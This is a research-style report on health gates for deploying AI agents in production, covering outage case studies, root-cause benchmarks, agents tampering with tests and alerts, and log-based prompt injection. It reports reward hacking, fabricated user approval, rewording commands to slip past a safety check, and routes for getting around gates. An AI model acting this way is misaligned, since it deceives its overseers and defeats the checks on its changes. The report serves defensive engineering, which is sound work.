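Some of the harm produced no errors. Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software didn't get error pages, but the software gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real people. A gate that checked only the error rate would have treated the older version as healthy.

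### AWS's outage in October 2025

At AWS, false readings caused automation to remove working capacity. Engineers had restored DynamoDB's address records by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time on October 20, but the outage had left other systems with a backlog. These included the system that distributes network settings, so new servers started without the settings they needed.

The problem then spread to AWS's load balancers:

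1. The health-check system brought new servers into use before their network settings had fully arrived.
2. Some checks failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy.
3. The system took these healthy machines out of service, then returned them when the next check succeeded.
4. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. This triggered an automatic failover between groups of data centres, which removed more capacity.
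5. Customers' connections failed wherever the remaining capacity was too small.

AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. and switched off the automatic failover at 9:36. All healthy capacity could then return to service, which ended the connection errors. The failed checks had also caused automation to shut down servers used by Lambda, AWS's service for running customers' code, while AWS was still having trouble starting new ones.

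### What automatic responses need

The damage from a false reading depends on what the automation does next. A gate that wrongly blocks a routine deployment delays the change, but automation that wrongly removes a server shifts its traffic to the remaining servers and can cause the failure it was meant to prevent.

Suppose that ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second, and 700 requests arrive each second. If automation removes three servers, the other seven will be at their limit. If it then removes a fourth because a health check failed by mistake, each of the remaining six will receive about 117 requests a second. Some will slow down and fail their own health checks, so the automation will remove them as well.

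AWS is therefore adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks trigger a failover, much like Reddit's limit on automatic shutdowns. In the example, the automation could remove at most two servers and then call an engineer. When the readings are right, though, the limit can leave broken servers in service. If five of the ten servers were really broken, three of them would remain and about 38% of requests would fail. But if all five were removed, the other five could handle only 500 of the 700 requests.

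The automation should also account for faulty checks. If many servers suddenly fail their checks while users' requests still succeed, a broken health-check system is a likely explanation. Restarting or removing the servers would then do harm, whether a simple program or an AI agent gave the command. Pausing routine deployments would be a safer first response because it doesn't reduce capacity.

### How well do agents diagnose faults?

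An agent might seem able to correct misleading readings, because it can compare metrics, logs and traces before reaching a conclusion. Researchers test this with recorded incidents for which they know the root cause. These were some of the best results for general-purpose agents in 2026:

| Benchmark | What counts as correct | Best score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Every requested detail of the cause | 46.1% | Huang and colleagues |
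| ITBench-AA | All causes, with a penalty for wrong additions | 56.2% | Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* |
| RCAtlas | The first component named is a cause | 88.9% | Bi and colleagues |
| RCABench | The first answer is right | 90.0% | *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) |

OpenRCA has 335 cases from a bank, a telecommunications system and an online market. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026), each case covers 30 minutes and can include about 2 GB of data. Depending on the question, the agent has to name the faulty component, the reason for the fault, the time it began (to within a minute), or a combination of these. An answer with one wrong detail doesn't count as fully correct.

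Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests whether agents can find the causes of 59 incidents on Kubernetes. An agent gets zero for an incident if it misses any of the causes. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are right, so naming the one true cause and one component that wasn't at fault earns 50%. The best model scored 47% in May. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score, 56.2%.

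Longer investigations didn't necessarily help. In the May results, GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 steps and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 steps and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated too much tended to list other symptoms as causes.

RCAtlas has 90 cases from eight public datasets. Its best result came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, a general coding agent that could write its own programs to analyse the data. This took under five minutes and cost about 26 cents per case. The best statistical method scored 38.9%, and random guessing would score 5.5%. The researchers didn't test Anthropic's Fable or Opus models.

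RCAtlas's cases are cleaner than many real incidents. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and kept 348, from which they chose the 90 in RCAtlas. They excluded any case with several faults, as well as 56 cases in which neither an AI judge nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the data. A health gate has to cope with both kinds of case. *Beyond Fault Localization* found that accuracy on RCABench generally fell as the chain of effects between the cause and the symptom got longer.

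Weaker models were also inconsistent. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three identical runs with Codex, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol stayed between 86.7% and 87.8%. A gate that relied on the weaker model could make different decisions from the same evidence.

### Why agents blame the wrong thing

Agents often settle on the most noticeable anomaly. Gopal and Krishnan observed that OpenRCA's own agent tended to choose the first one it detected. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that blamed a network-error counter because it had risen the most, although that counter was always noisy under load. The real cause was an overloaded program whose processor use had risen by a smaller amount, but from almost nothing.

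Knowledge of the particular system helps with diagnosis. Gopal and Krishnan used an AI system to turn past mistakes on one copy of an online market into rules about which readings distinguish which faults. On a second copy, the rules raised the share of fully correct diagnoses from 14.1% to 35.9%. The rules came from cases with known answers, so a team would need good records of its past incidents to do the same.

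Strict procedures can lead agents to the wrong diagnosis. In the inventory case, one agent followed a fixed procedure that didn't include reading the logs, and it wrongly blamed the shopping cart. Agents that could choose what to examine found more than a thousand log lines recording refused connections and identified the inventory service as the cause. A gate that checks only a fixed list of readings similarly misses problems that appear only elsewhere.

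Agents can identify the right root cause without enough evidence to support it. Fu and colleagues report that agents on another benchmark, *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), identified 76% of root causes, but that the evidence they had gathered fully supported the diagnosis only 38% of the time. An engineer who checks a correct diagnosis may therefore find that it doesn't follow from the data.

In most of these tests, the agent is also told that something is wrong. Of the 13 benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, only ORCA-bench fully includes cases with no fault, and one other partly does. On ORCA-bench, the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. The scores in the table are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy system, and that rate matters a great deal when harmful changes are rare.

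An agent's diagnosis should not be enough to open a gate. Suppose an agent requests a deployment during an incident and diagnoses the fault as lying in an unrelated service. Even if it were right 87% of the time, as GPT-6.1 Sol was on RCAtlas, about one in eight of these deployments would go to a service that was part of the problem. The diagnosis is more useful as advice to the engineer who decides whether to deploy.

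### Combining independent signals

A gate can reduce false alarms by requiring two signals to agree. Suppose that the earlier gate gets a second signal, which is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently. If the gate stops a change only when both signals are bad, the daily results are:

- Harmful changes stopped: 5 × 90% × 90% = 4.05
- Harmless changes stopped: 995 × 2% × 2% = 0.4
- Share of stops that are right: 4.05 ÷ 4.45 = 91%

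The gate would stop four or five changes a day instead of 24, but it would miss almost twice as many harmful changes. About 40 more changes would fail on just one signal. The gate could give these a longer canary release, which collects more data without taking an engineer's time.

The calculation works only if the signals don't fail together. At AWS, the late network settings affected new servers and also made health checks fail on healthy ones, so two checks that relied on those settings could have been wrong at once. Two metrics from the same monitoring system can also share a delay or a fault. Cloudflare's status page was independent of Cloudflare's network, but it happened to fail during the outage, which made the attack theory more convincing.

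### Google's Detectr

User reports provide very different evidence from server metrics. Google's Detectr uses the Gemini language model to find outages in social media posts, customer support requests and product forums. It removes irrelevant posts, groups similar reports, discards groups that don't seem to describe an outage, and sends a structured report to the team responsible.

Such reports can reveal harm that no metric measures, such as a wrong price or a button that does nothing. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that the effort of writing a complaint filters out some noise, and that the number of complaints indicates how serious the problem is. Teams at Google Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search use Detectr, which has been the main way they learned of many outages. Google credits it with reducing customer impact by hundreds of hours in total, but doesn't report how many of Detectr's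 warnings were false or how long after the first failure they arrived.

Detectr can help a gate close, but it gives weaker evidence for reopening one. Users have to notice a problem and complain before Detectr can detect anything, and a service with few users may never receive enough complaints. A lack of reports at 3 a.m. may only mean customers are asleep. Outsiders could also post false complaints to keep a gate closed.

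### Recording "unknown" as a reading

A gate should be able to classify a system as "unknown" as well as "healthy" or "unhealthy". In the inventory case, the error count of zero was not evidence of health because there were no requests. A team could treat the error rate as unknown unless the service had received at least 500 requests in the last five minutes and the newest data was less than two minutes old. The inventory service, with no traffic, would show as unknown, and the gate would apply its rules for missing readings.

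Erman and colleagues suggest a similar approach to an agent's own records. Their design stores how fresh the agent's observations were when it made a plan, and raises an alarm when certain records are missing. For example, if an agent tried to reserve network capacity and no record confirmed the result, the system would not assume the reservation had succeeded. The researchers propose a way to test the design but have not yet reported results.

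An invalid answer can be harder to handle than a missing one. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the October outage, the system returned invalid data instead, and the site blocked legitimate customers from viewing or creating support cases. A gate should therefore check both that a reading has arrived and that it is plausible. A reading of zero requests is probably wrong for a service that normally handles 1,450 a minute, and a negative error rate is impossible.

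### Checking the service from outside

An outside check tests what users experience without relying on the service's own telemetry. For example, a shop could make a test purchase every minute from five places around the world and close the gate if at least three failed. This would catch an unreachable service even if its internal error count stayed at zero.

During Cloudflare's November outage, ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, recorded error messages that pointed to a failure on the servers rather than in the network connection. The messages helped narrow down where the fault was, but they weren't enough to identify the data file.

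The people and programs that use an outside check also need to reach its results during an outage. Cloudflare's customer dashboard was mostly working in November, but most users couldn't log in because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that was down. If a gate's test results were behind a similar login, the gate would lose its outside evidence during an outage.

Outside checks cover only the cases someone thought to test. A test purchase with one bank's card would still succeed while every customer of another bank was unable to pay. A team can rotate the cards, products and locations it uses, but each combination then gets fewer tests. With 50 banks and one purchase a minute, a fault at one bank could go unnoticed for up to 50 minutes.

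## How might an agent manipulate the signals that gate it?

An agent can also distort the health signals that restrict it. Signal tampering means changing a signal's reading without changing the health it should measure. For example, an agent might loosen a failing test or switch off an alert. It need not intend harm, because a false reading may be the easiest way to finish its work.

### Why a closed gate gives an agent a reason to tamper

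The argument has four premises:

- The agent's training or instructions reward it for finishing tasks.
- A closed gate stops it from finishing.
- The agent can change the reading that the gate uses.
- The gate can't distinguish a changed reading from a real recovery.

If all of these are true, tampering serves the agent's task as well as a real repair does, and it may be quicker.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a similar problem in reinforcement learning, which trains agents with a numerical reward. In their terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward the agent observes.

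In one example, an agent should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. If it can alter the reward rule, its best strategy is to make the rule reward rocks too and collect both. If it can alter only the rule's input, it can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A health gate has the same two weaknesses. Suppose a gate closes when more than 5% of payments fail, and 7% are failing. An agent could open it by raising the limit to 10%, or by dropping half the failures from the count, which would lower the reading to about 3.5%.

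The incentive to manipulate a signal is weaker when the agent needs that signal for its own work. A repair agent that corrupts the error rate can no longer use it to check whether a repair worked, while an agent adding a new feature loses much less by corrupting it.

An agent also won't necessarily act on an incentive to tamper. The diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use can rule out an instrumental goal, but they can't prove that one exists. An agent may not notice the opportunity, or its training may discourage tampering.

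### When the same tests are the goal and the gate

Coding agents can have a stronger reason to tamper, because the tests that gate their changes often also define their task. A developer asks an agent to make failing tests pass, and the merge gate then checks those same tests. An agent that weakens the tests therefore appears to complete the task and also gets its change through the gate.

If a spent error budget blocks a deployment, the agent can try again when the budget recovers, but waiting won't make a test pass if it fails because the code is wrong.

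### Five ways around a gate

Suppose that an agent wants to change the checkout service with the 7% failure rate. It could get around a gate in several ways:

| Route | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken a test or threshold | Raise the limit from 5% to 10% | A failure rate of 7% counts as healthy |
| Silence an alert | Mark the service as under maintenance | The alert disappears |
| Split a change | Restart 20 servers in groups of four, when restarting more than five needs approval | Each request stays below the limit |
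| Choose when to act | Deploy at 3 a.m. | Too few people are shopping to reveal a new fault |
| Move the harm | Accept every payment at once and process it later in a background job | The checkout records no failures |

An agent that splits a change or chooses a quiet hour exploits gaps in the gate's rules. The readings stay accurate, so this isn't strictly signal tampering. An agent could also rush its changes through before a gate closes, as some traders rush to trade before a halt.

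A team can't ban these actions outright, because all of them can be good engineering. Small changes are easier to test and undo, deployments at night affect fewer users, and staff mute alerts during planned maintenance. The gate can instead add up related actions, so that five restarts of four servers count as 20 server restarts. It can also require a minimum number of requests before it treats a reading as healthy.

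Moving harm is the hardest manipulation to block because nobody measures the harm where it ends up. In the payment example, a gate would need to check whether the shop eventually received the money.

### How deleting an alert lowers a severity score

STRATUS, which keeps or undoes each repair according to a severity score, gives a clear example of the problem. In the earlier example, each alert added 1 to the score and each violated service agreement or unhealthy machine added 3, for a total of 12. Deleting alerts changes the score but leaves the fault in place:

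| Action | Calculation | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 6 + 3 | 12 |
| Delete one alert | 2 + 6 + 3 | 11 |
| Delete all three alerts | 0 + 6 + 3 | 9 |
| Delete all three alerts and violate another agreement | 0 + 9 + 3 | 12 |

The rule would keep every one of these changes, and STRATUS's guarantee that severity never rises would still hold, because none of them raises severity above 12. Deleting all the alerts gives a score of 9, the same as a successful repair in the earlier example. In the last row, the system is worse off than before, but the missing alerts hide the damage.

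This follows from the formula alone, not from observed behavior of STRATUS's agents. One remedy is to save the list of alerts before each repair and count any that have since disappeared as still active. The last row would then score 3 + 9 + 3 = 15, and the system would undo the change.

### How often coding agents cheat on impossible tests

Early research focused on detecting tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets in which every measurement could look good even though the desired outcome had not occurred, and compared ways of identifying those cases. Later experiments measured how often agents tamper when they are allowed to act.

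*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted the task description. For example, if the description implied that a function should return 2, the altered test might require 3. The instructions told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

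The benchmark has 349 tasks based on repairs to real software projects and 103 shorter programming problems. When the researchers changed one expected value in a test, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software repairs but only 2.9% of the short problems. When they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, it cheated on 54% of the repairs.

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, used more varied methods:

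- They edited the tests.
- They changed how the program compares values, so that wrong answers counted as equal to right ones.
- They counted how often a test called a function and returned a different answer each time.
- They recognised a test's particular input and returned the answer that it required.

In one case, a test required an error code to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 made the error code count as equal to any text, so both comparisons succeeded. A gate that only protected the test files would have missed this.

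Letting agents resubmit after a failure also raised their average cheating rate on contradictory tests from 33% to 38%, and the share of ordinary tasks they solved from 80% to 83%. Agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, so watching only the difficult ones wouldn't be enough.

These rates come from tasks that no agent could pass honestly, whereas most tests in daily work are correct. If 2% of tasks had a wrong test and an agent cheated on half of those, it would cheat on 1% of tasks. A team making 50 changes a day would then merge about one change produced by cheating every two days. But agents also cheat on tasks that can be passed honestly. NIST, the US standards agency, cites observations by the evaluator METR that models tried to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code, and often succeeded.

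### What newer models do

Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks, though less often in some tests. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party guide to one of Anthropic's system cards (reports on how a model performed in testing), compares two models on impossible coding problems. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% of them, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, on 37.5%. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rates to 37.5% and 20%.

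Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes cheating during training. An automatic classifier checked for attempts to find answers, reference solutions or hidden tests outside the task's own materials. On shared tasks, it flagged such attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of each recent model's episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. In a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models.

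The low rate of rewarded cheating is therefore weak evidence that the model rarely tries to cheat. The rate may be low partly because the training tasks were hard to cheat on, and an agent with access to production might find easier opportunities. However, Anthropic cautions that whether an attempt is bad often depends on its context.

Training can also accidentally teach agents to cheat. Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use environments, in which a model operates programs on a screen, rewarded cheating or allowed it. Models searched for answer files or tampered with the software running the task. Mythos 5.1 cheated about 15% of the time on new tasks of this kind. Anthropic has removed the affected environments from future training until it improves them.

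Some of the most relevant cases come from Anthropic's own use of Fable 5.1:

- A check required a user's explicit approval before a deletion. The model satisfied the check with a quotation that the user had never written.
- A faulty security check was blocking all of the model's version-control commands. It reworded one so that the check wouldn't recognise it, but another safeguard blocked the command.
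- Someone asked the model to count consecutive alerts that no person had answered. It claimed that a user had praised its work, and reset the count.

The last case involved a health signal. If a gate had closed after three unanswered alerts, the invented message could have reopened it.

Anthropic's monitoring found the first two kinds of these cases in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses and placed the counter reset in a group that made up less than 0.001%. A million responses could still include up to 100 cases of each of the first two kinds, plus any that the monitoring missed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings, according to a company account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026).

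Agents can't be the only source of evidence about their own tampering. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

Tests may also understate the problem. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task. But if the pattern holds more widely, a team that tests an agent in an obvious test environment could underestimate how often it takes shortcuts.

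### Clumsy repair, a badly stated task or strategy?

An agent may weaken a test out of crude habit, or in a mistaken attempt to do what the user intended, rather than to defeat a gate. The post *why do models task game* raises both possibilities.

An agent that wrongly changes a test may be attempting a clumsy repair, because developers often have good reasons to change tests. If a shop raises its minimum order for free delivery from $50 to $60, the old test should fail and someone should update it. An agent may wrongly conclude that a failing test is outdated in this way. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 defended one wrong change as necessary for "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task or made an excuse.

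There is stronger evidence that badly stated tasks explain a lot of cheating. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra plays chess to show its "ability". Astra used a separate chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five games. With so few games, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, but even that would be a large drop from 20 out of 20. The original wording doesn't explain everything, though, because Astra never disclosed in its final answers that it had used the program.

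Clearer rules also changed the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.5, which had combined permitted steps to get around a restriction. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model stopped doing this when the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent the change by any route. On the short problems in *ImpossibleBench*, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on contradictory tests from 92% to 1%.

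But a lot of cheating often remains even when the instructions are clear. On the software repairs, the strict version lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. In *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure*, four models often cheated on an impossible sorting task even when the prompt forbade it, and they often acknowledged being dishonest, which suggests they understood the rule and broke it anyway.

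Knowingly breaking a rule to finish one task still isn't evidence of a longer-term plan. Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, gave Gemini models opportunities to pursue their own goals while working on Google's code. The models didn't do so unprompted, but they sometimes did when the prompt gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act more independently.

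A team could separate these explanations by experiment. It could give an agent the same failing test under two conditions, one where the test blocks its deployment and one where the test doesn't affect its permissions. A clumsy agent would weaken the test about equally often in both. If tampering were more common when the test blocked the deployment, the team could then state the rule clearly and let the agent hand the problem to a person. Misunderstanding would be a poor explanation for any remaining tampering, especially if the agent concealed it or stopped when it expected someone to check.

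The published results fit a mixture of explanations. The large effects of wording suggest that tasks were badly stated. Bad wording is a poor explanation for the invented approval, however, because the quotation was exactly what the check required. The reset counter may have been an ordinary fabrication with no purpose.

A gate fails in all of these cases, whatever the agent's motive, because it depends on the reading. A clumsy agent may disable a noisy alert that would have caught the next fault. An agent that takes "clear the alert" literally may leave the current fault in place. A strategic agent could do either, and could choose the change reviewers were least likely to notice. Clearer instructions should help most with misunderstandings, but only controls outside the agent would work against a strategic one.

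### Which premise each defence removes

Most defences try to stop the agent from changing the reading, but a team can also attack the other premises:

| Defence | Premise it removes or weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train the agent so that tampering earns nothing | Tampering helps the agent earn its reward | Needs control over training |
| Let the agent hand over a blocked task | A closed gate stops it from finishing | More interruptions for people |
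| Deny write access to tests, monitors and rules | The agent can change the reading | The agent can't correct real mistakes in them |
| Hide the tests | The agent can tailor its work to the reading | The agent solves fewer tasks |
| Use a separate agent to write tests | The agent can change the reading | More computing, and a second source of mistakes |
| Make some checks permanent | The agent can change the reading | Outdated checks continue to block work |
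| Review changes to monitoring | The gate can't distinguish tampering from recovery | Reviewers' time |

Everitt and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive to tamper during training, because they expect sufficiently capable agents to find ways around most barriers. In one of their designs, the agent judges its plans by its current reward rule, so it gains nothing by changing the rule it will use later.

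A company that buys a model usually can't retrain it in this way, but its gate can apply a similar principle by checking each change against the tests and limits that were in place beforehand. If an agent raises the error limit from 5% to 10% and deploys new code in the same request, the gate would apply the 5% limit. The looser limit would apply to later requests, so someone would still have to review it.

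One of the easiest defences to add is an option for the agent to hand over a task. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It also slightly reduced how many ordinary tasks agents solved, presumably because they sometimes gave up too early.

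### Read-only access and hidden tests

Making tests read-only stops an agent from editing them, and doesn't reduce ordinary performance the way hiding the tests does. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests. But an agent can still cheat by recognising a test's input or changing how the program compares values.

Production has a similar gap, because the code that an agent edits often produces the readings that the gate uses. Even without access to the monitoring system, an agent could rewrite the checkout code so that it no longer records declined payments as failures. The gate therefore needs some readings from outside that code, such as failures counted by the load balancer or regular test purchases. Complaints to customer support are also useful, because an agent working on the checkout normally can't edit them.

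Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe agent identities that receive only the access needed for a task, when they need it. A company could use such identities to deny agents write access to monitors while letting engineers keep it.

Hidden tests reduced successful cheating in *ImpossibleBench* to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they had less information about what the code should do. Keeping the tests out of the agent's working folder isn't enough if the agent can find them elsewhere. Anthropic's classifier checked for this kind of search. An agent may also infer a hidden test's contents from repeated passes and failures, so the team may need to limit the number of submissions.

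### Tests from a second agent

A separate agent can write the tests from the task's description, without seeing the code. The agent that writes the code then can't choose tests that miss its mistakes.

The two agents may still make the same mistake. Suppose each misreads 5% of descriptions. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same description only 0.25% of the time. If they use the same model, they may misread nearly the same descriptions, and wrong code would then pass the tests almost 5% of the time. Using a different model for the tests should reduce this overlap, though both models could still misread an ambiguous sentence.

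The testing agent can also write a test that contradicts the description, which creates the same kind of impossible task as those in *ImpossibleBench*. The coding agent therefore needs a way to dispute a test without editing it.

### Checks that an agent can't remove

*Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system that examines every proposed change before saving it. Developers can mark a check as permanent, and the system then rejects any change that removes or weakens that check. Changes to the rules must also pass the existing rules. Gorinevski used the system while three families of language models built a 100,000-line program.

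The guarantee covers only faults that a check describes. A change that makes the program slower can pass if no check measures speed, and a check may be wrong. The number of checks can never fall, so outdated ones could accumulate as the system grows. A team could limit this by making only a few basic checks permanent, such as a check that customers can pay.

Check results need protection as well. An agent could test one version of a program and deploy another, or reuse a passing result from before someone tightened the tests. Jarmak recommends tying each result to the exact versions of the code and the checking program, and to the environment in which the check ran. A failed version keeps its result, and the corrected one needs a new check. Replit's agent, which made up test results, couldn't have satisfied a gate that accepted only results tied to a real run.

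### What a reviewer has to look for

Reviewing every change to a test would take too much time, because most new features need new tests. Suppose agents make 30 changes to tests a day, and six of those remove or loosen a test. If each review takes ten minutes, checking all 30 would take five hours, while checking only the six would take one. Changes to alerts and thresholds are rarer, so a person could review all of them.

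A program can easily flag a deleted test or a higher error limit, but code that behaves correctly only when a test calls it is much harder to flag. Zhong and colleagues asked language models to look for cheating in agents' work. The models caught 86% to 89% of cases on short problems but only 42% to 65% on software repairs. Some of the cases they missed came with plausible explanations, such as backward compatibility. Giving the reviewer the code changes without the agent's explanation may help, although honest explanations can save time.

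A team can check its monitors by introducing a harmless fault at random times. For example, it could make a test purchase fail and confirm that the alert appears. This would catch a silenced alert, whatever the reason, but not a change that affects only real customers' purchases.

### When a repair agent has to fix a monitor

A strict ban on changing monitors would sometimes prolong an outage. During AWS's October 2025 outage, failed health checks took working servers out of service, and engineers restored capacity by switching off an automatic failover. A repair agent without access to these controls could have diagnosed the problem but could not have applied that fix.

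The agent could instead propose the exact change for an engineer to approve, with an expiry time after which the original setting returns. Until then, the gate should treat the affected reading as unknown and rely on other evidence. If an agent mutes a faulty error-rate alert, for instance, the gate could require successful test purchases before it allows any other action, so that the mute would not give the agent more freedom than it had before.

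For permanent changes to a monitor, the team can run the old and new versions side by side. Suppose an agent says an alert is too sensitive and proposes raising its limit from 5% to 8%. Engineers can check whether customers were able to pay when the reading was between those limits. If many were not, the old limit was correct.

The team could also assign monitor repairs to an agent whose own tasks don't depend on the gate. That agent would gain nothing from a false recovery, though it could still misunderstand the fault. This arrangement needs a second agent to be available during an incident, and a person to take over if the failed monitor gates both agents.

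## How can outsiders forge health signals, and what stops them?

Outsiders can change a monitoring system's readings without having access to it, because the system records what they do. A customer who mistypes a web address adds a line to a log and raises an error count by one. An attacker can do the same on purpose, to change a number that a gate checks or to leave text in the log for an agent to read.

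### Why strangers write part of the telemetry

Engineers need to know what the user sent when a request fails, so an error log may contain the username someone tried, the page they requested and their browser's user-agent string. Traces may include the full web address of each request. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, point out that cloud providers copy such values into their records word for word, so an attacker can write part of what a language model later reads.

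Outsiders affect metrics, even though metrics contain no sentences, because every request they send can change the traffic count, the error rate and the average response time.

An attacker could have three different aims:

| Aim | Example | What tests have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Make a failing system look healthy, so that a gate stays open | Send many easy requests to lower the share that fail | Planted text made an AI analyst overlook attacks, but the test included no health gate |
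| Make a healthy system look faulty, so that a gate stops agents | Request pages that don't exist | Outside requests set off alerts on working applications, but the test included no health gate |
| Steer a repair agent toward a harmful fix | Plant a false explanation in an error log | Agents recommended the harmful fix in most trials |

### AIOpsDoom

The strongest evidence is for attacks that steer a repair agent. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes an automated attack called AIOpsDoom. (AIOps means AI for IT operations.) The attack uses only an application's public pages to insert a false explanation of a fault, and a matching fix, into the telemetry.

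The researchers tested every combination of:

- three test applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking service
- two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Flash, which also supervises the agent's workflow and draws on past failures
- two OpenAI models: GPT-4o and GPT-4.1
- three harmful fixes: adding an untrusted source of software, returning a program to a version with known security holes, and weakening a security setting

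They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. None of the applications had a real fault, but the agents proposed the attacker's fix in 90% of trials. The attack succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against GPT-4.1, the stronger model. It succeeded least often (82%) on the hotel service, which recorded only web addresses. The encoding of those addresses garbled the planted text.

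The attack doesn't need an alert to start the agent. When Flash with GPT-4.1 inspected the applications on a schedule, it proposed the harmful fix in 11 of 15 trials.

The trials counted what agents proposed, and an enforcement point could still refuse to carry it out. For example, Google's control system gives agents a fixed list of tools, which might not include one for adding a software source. But the harmful fix that succeeded most often, at 93%, was returning to an older version. It resembles an ordinary rollback, so a rule that limits repair agents to rollbacks could allow it. A gate could limit this risk by allowing rollbacks only to versions that the service ran recently and that have no known security holes.

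### Why false advice worked when commands failed

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten ordinary prompt injections, pieces of text that tell a model to abandon its instructions. They ran each three times against GPT-4o in the easiest setup, and none succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious in about half of the runs and ignored it in most of the others.

AIOpsDoom's text describes a cause and a fix, which the agent is looking for, rather than telling it to abandon its task. This makes the text hard to filter. Of three detectors the researchers tried, two missed every attack and the third caught only 15%.

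The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one trial, the planted text blamed the web server, and the agent looked up the server's exact version number and added it. An engineer who checked that number would find it correct. Human approval is therefore weaker protection than it seems, unless the approval request shows where each claim came from. An engineer would be more suspicious if they saw that the explanation came from the username field of a failed request.

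### Are newer models harder to mislead?

No published study seems to have repeated AIOpsDoom on the leading models of late 2026. The closest is by Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, who gave eight models cloud logs and error reports containing planted commands. Each model faced 32 attacks five times, and the test system intercepted dangerous commands before they could run. Shah also gave the models harmless records for comparison. These are the results for four of the models:

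| Model | Tried to run the planted command | Tried to run any dangerous command | Same, with harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Sonnet never tried to run a planted command, but it tried other dangerous commands in about a fifth of the attacks and in none of the 50 harmless trials, so the planted text may still have influenced it. Opus tried dangerous commands about as often with harmless records as in the attacks, so its main problem was that it tended to act on whatever it read.

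Models differ so much that AIOpsDoom's 90% is a poor estimate for any current agent. Claude's low rates don't prove that it is safe, because Shah used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker could adapt the text to a particular model.

Telling the models to investigate without making repairs cut the rate at which they tried planted commands to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still tried them 30% of the time. A team can get the same benefit more reliably by giving its investigating agent read-only access. Filters helped much less: Microsoft's caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both flagged the same text when it appeared without the surrounding log.

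At least one commercial product has had this weakness. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), a notice from the security company Tenable, describes how text in a log could make Google's cloud assistant show a user a fraudulent link. Tenable reported the problem in December 2024, and by March 2025 Google had stopped the assistant from showing clickable links in log summaries. The notice doesn't report any attacks on customers.

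### Making trouble look harmless

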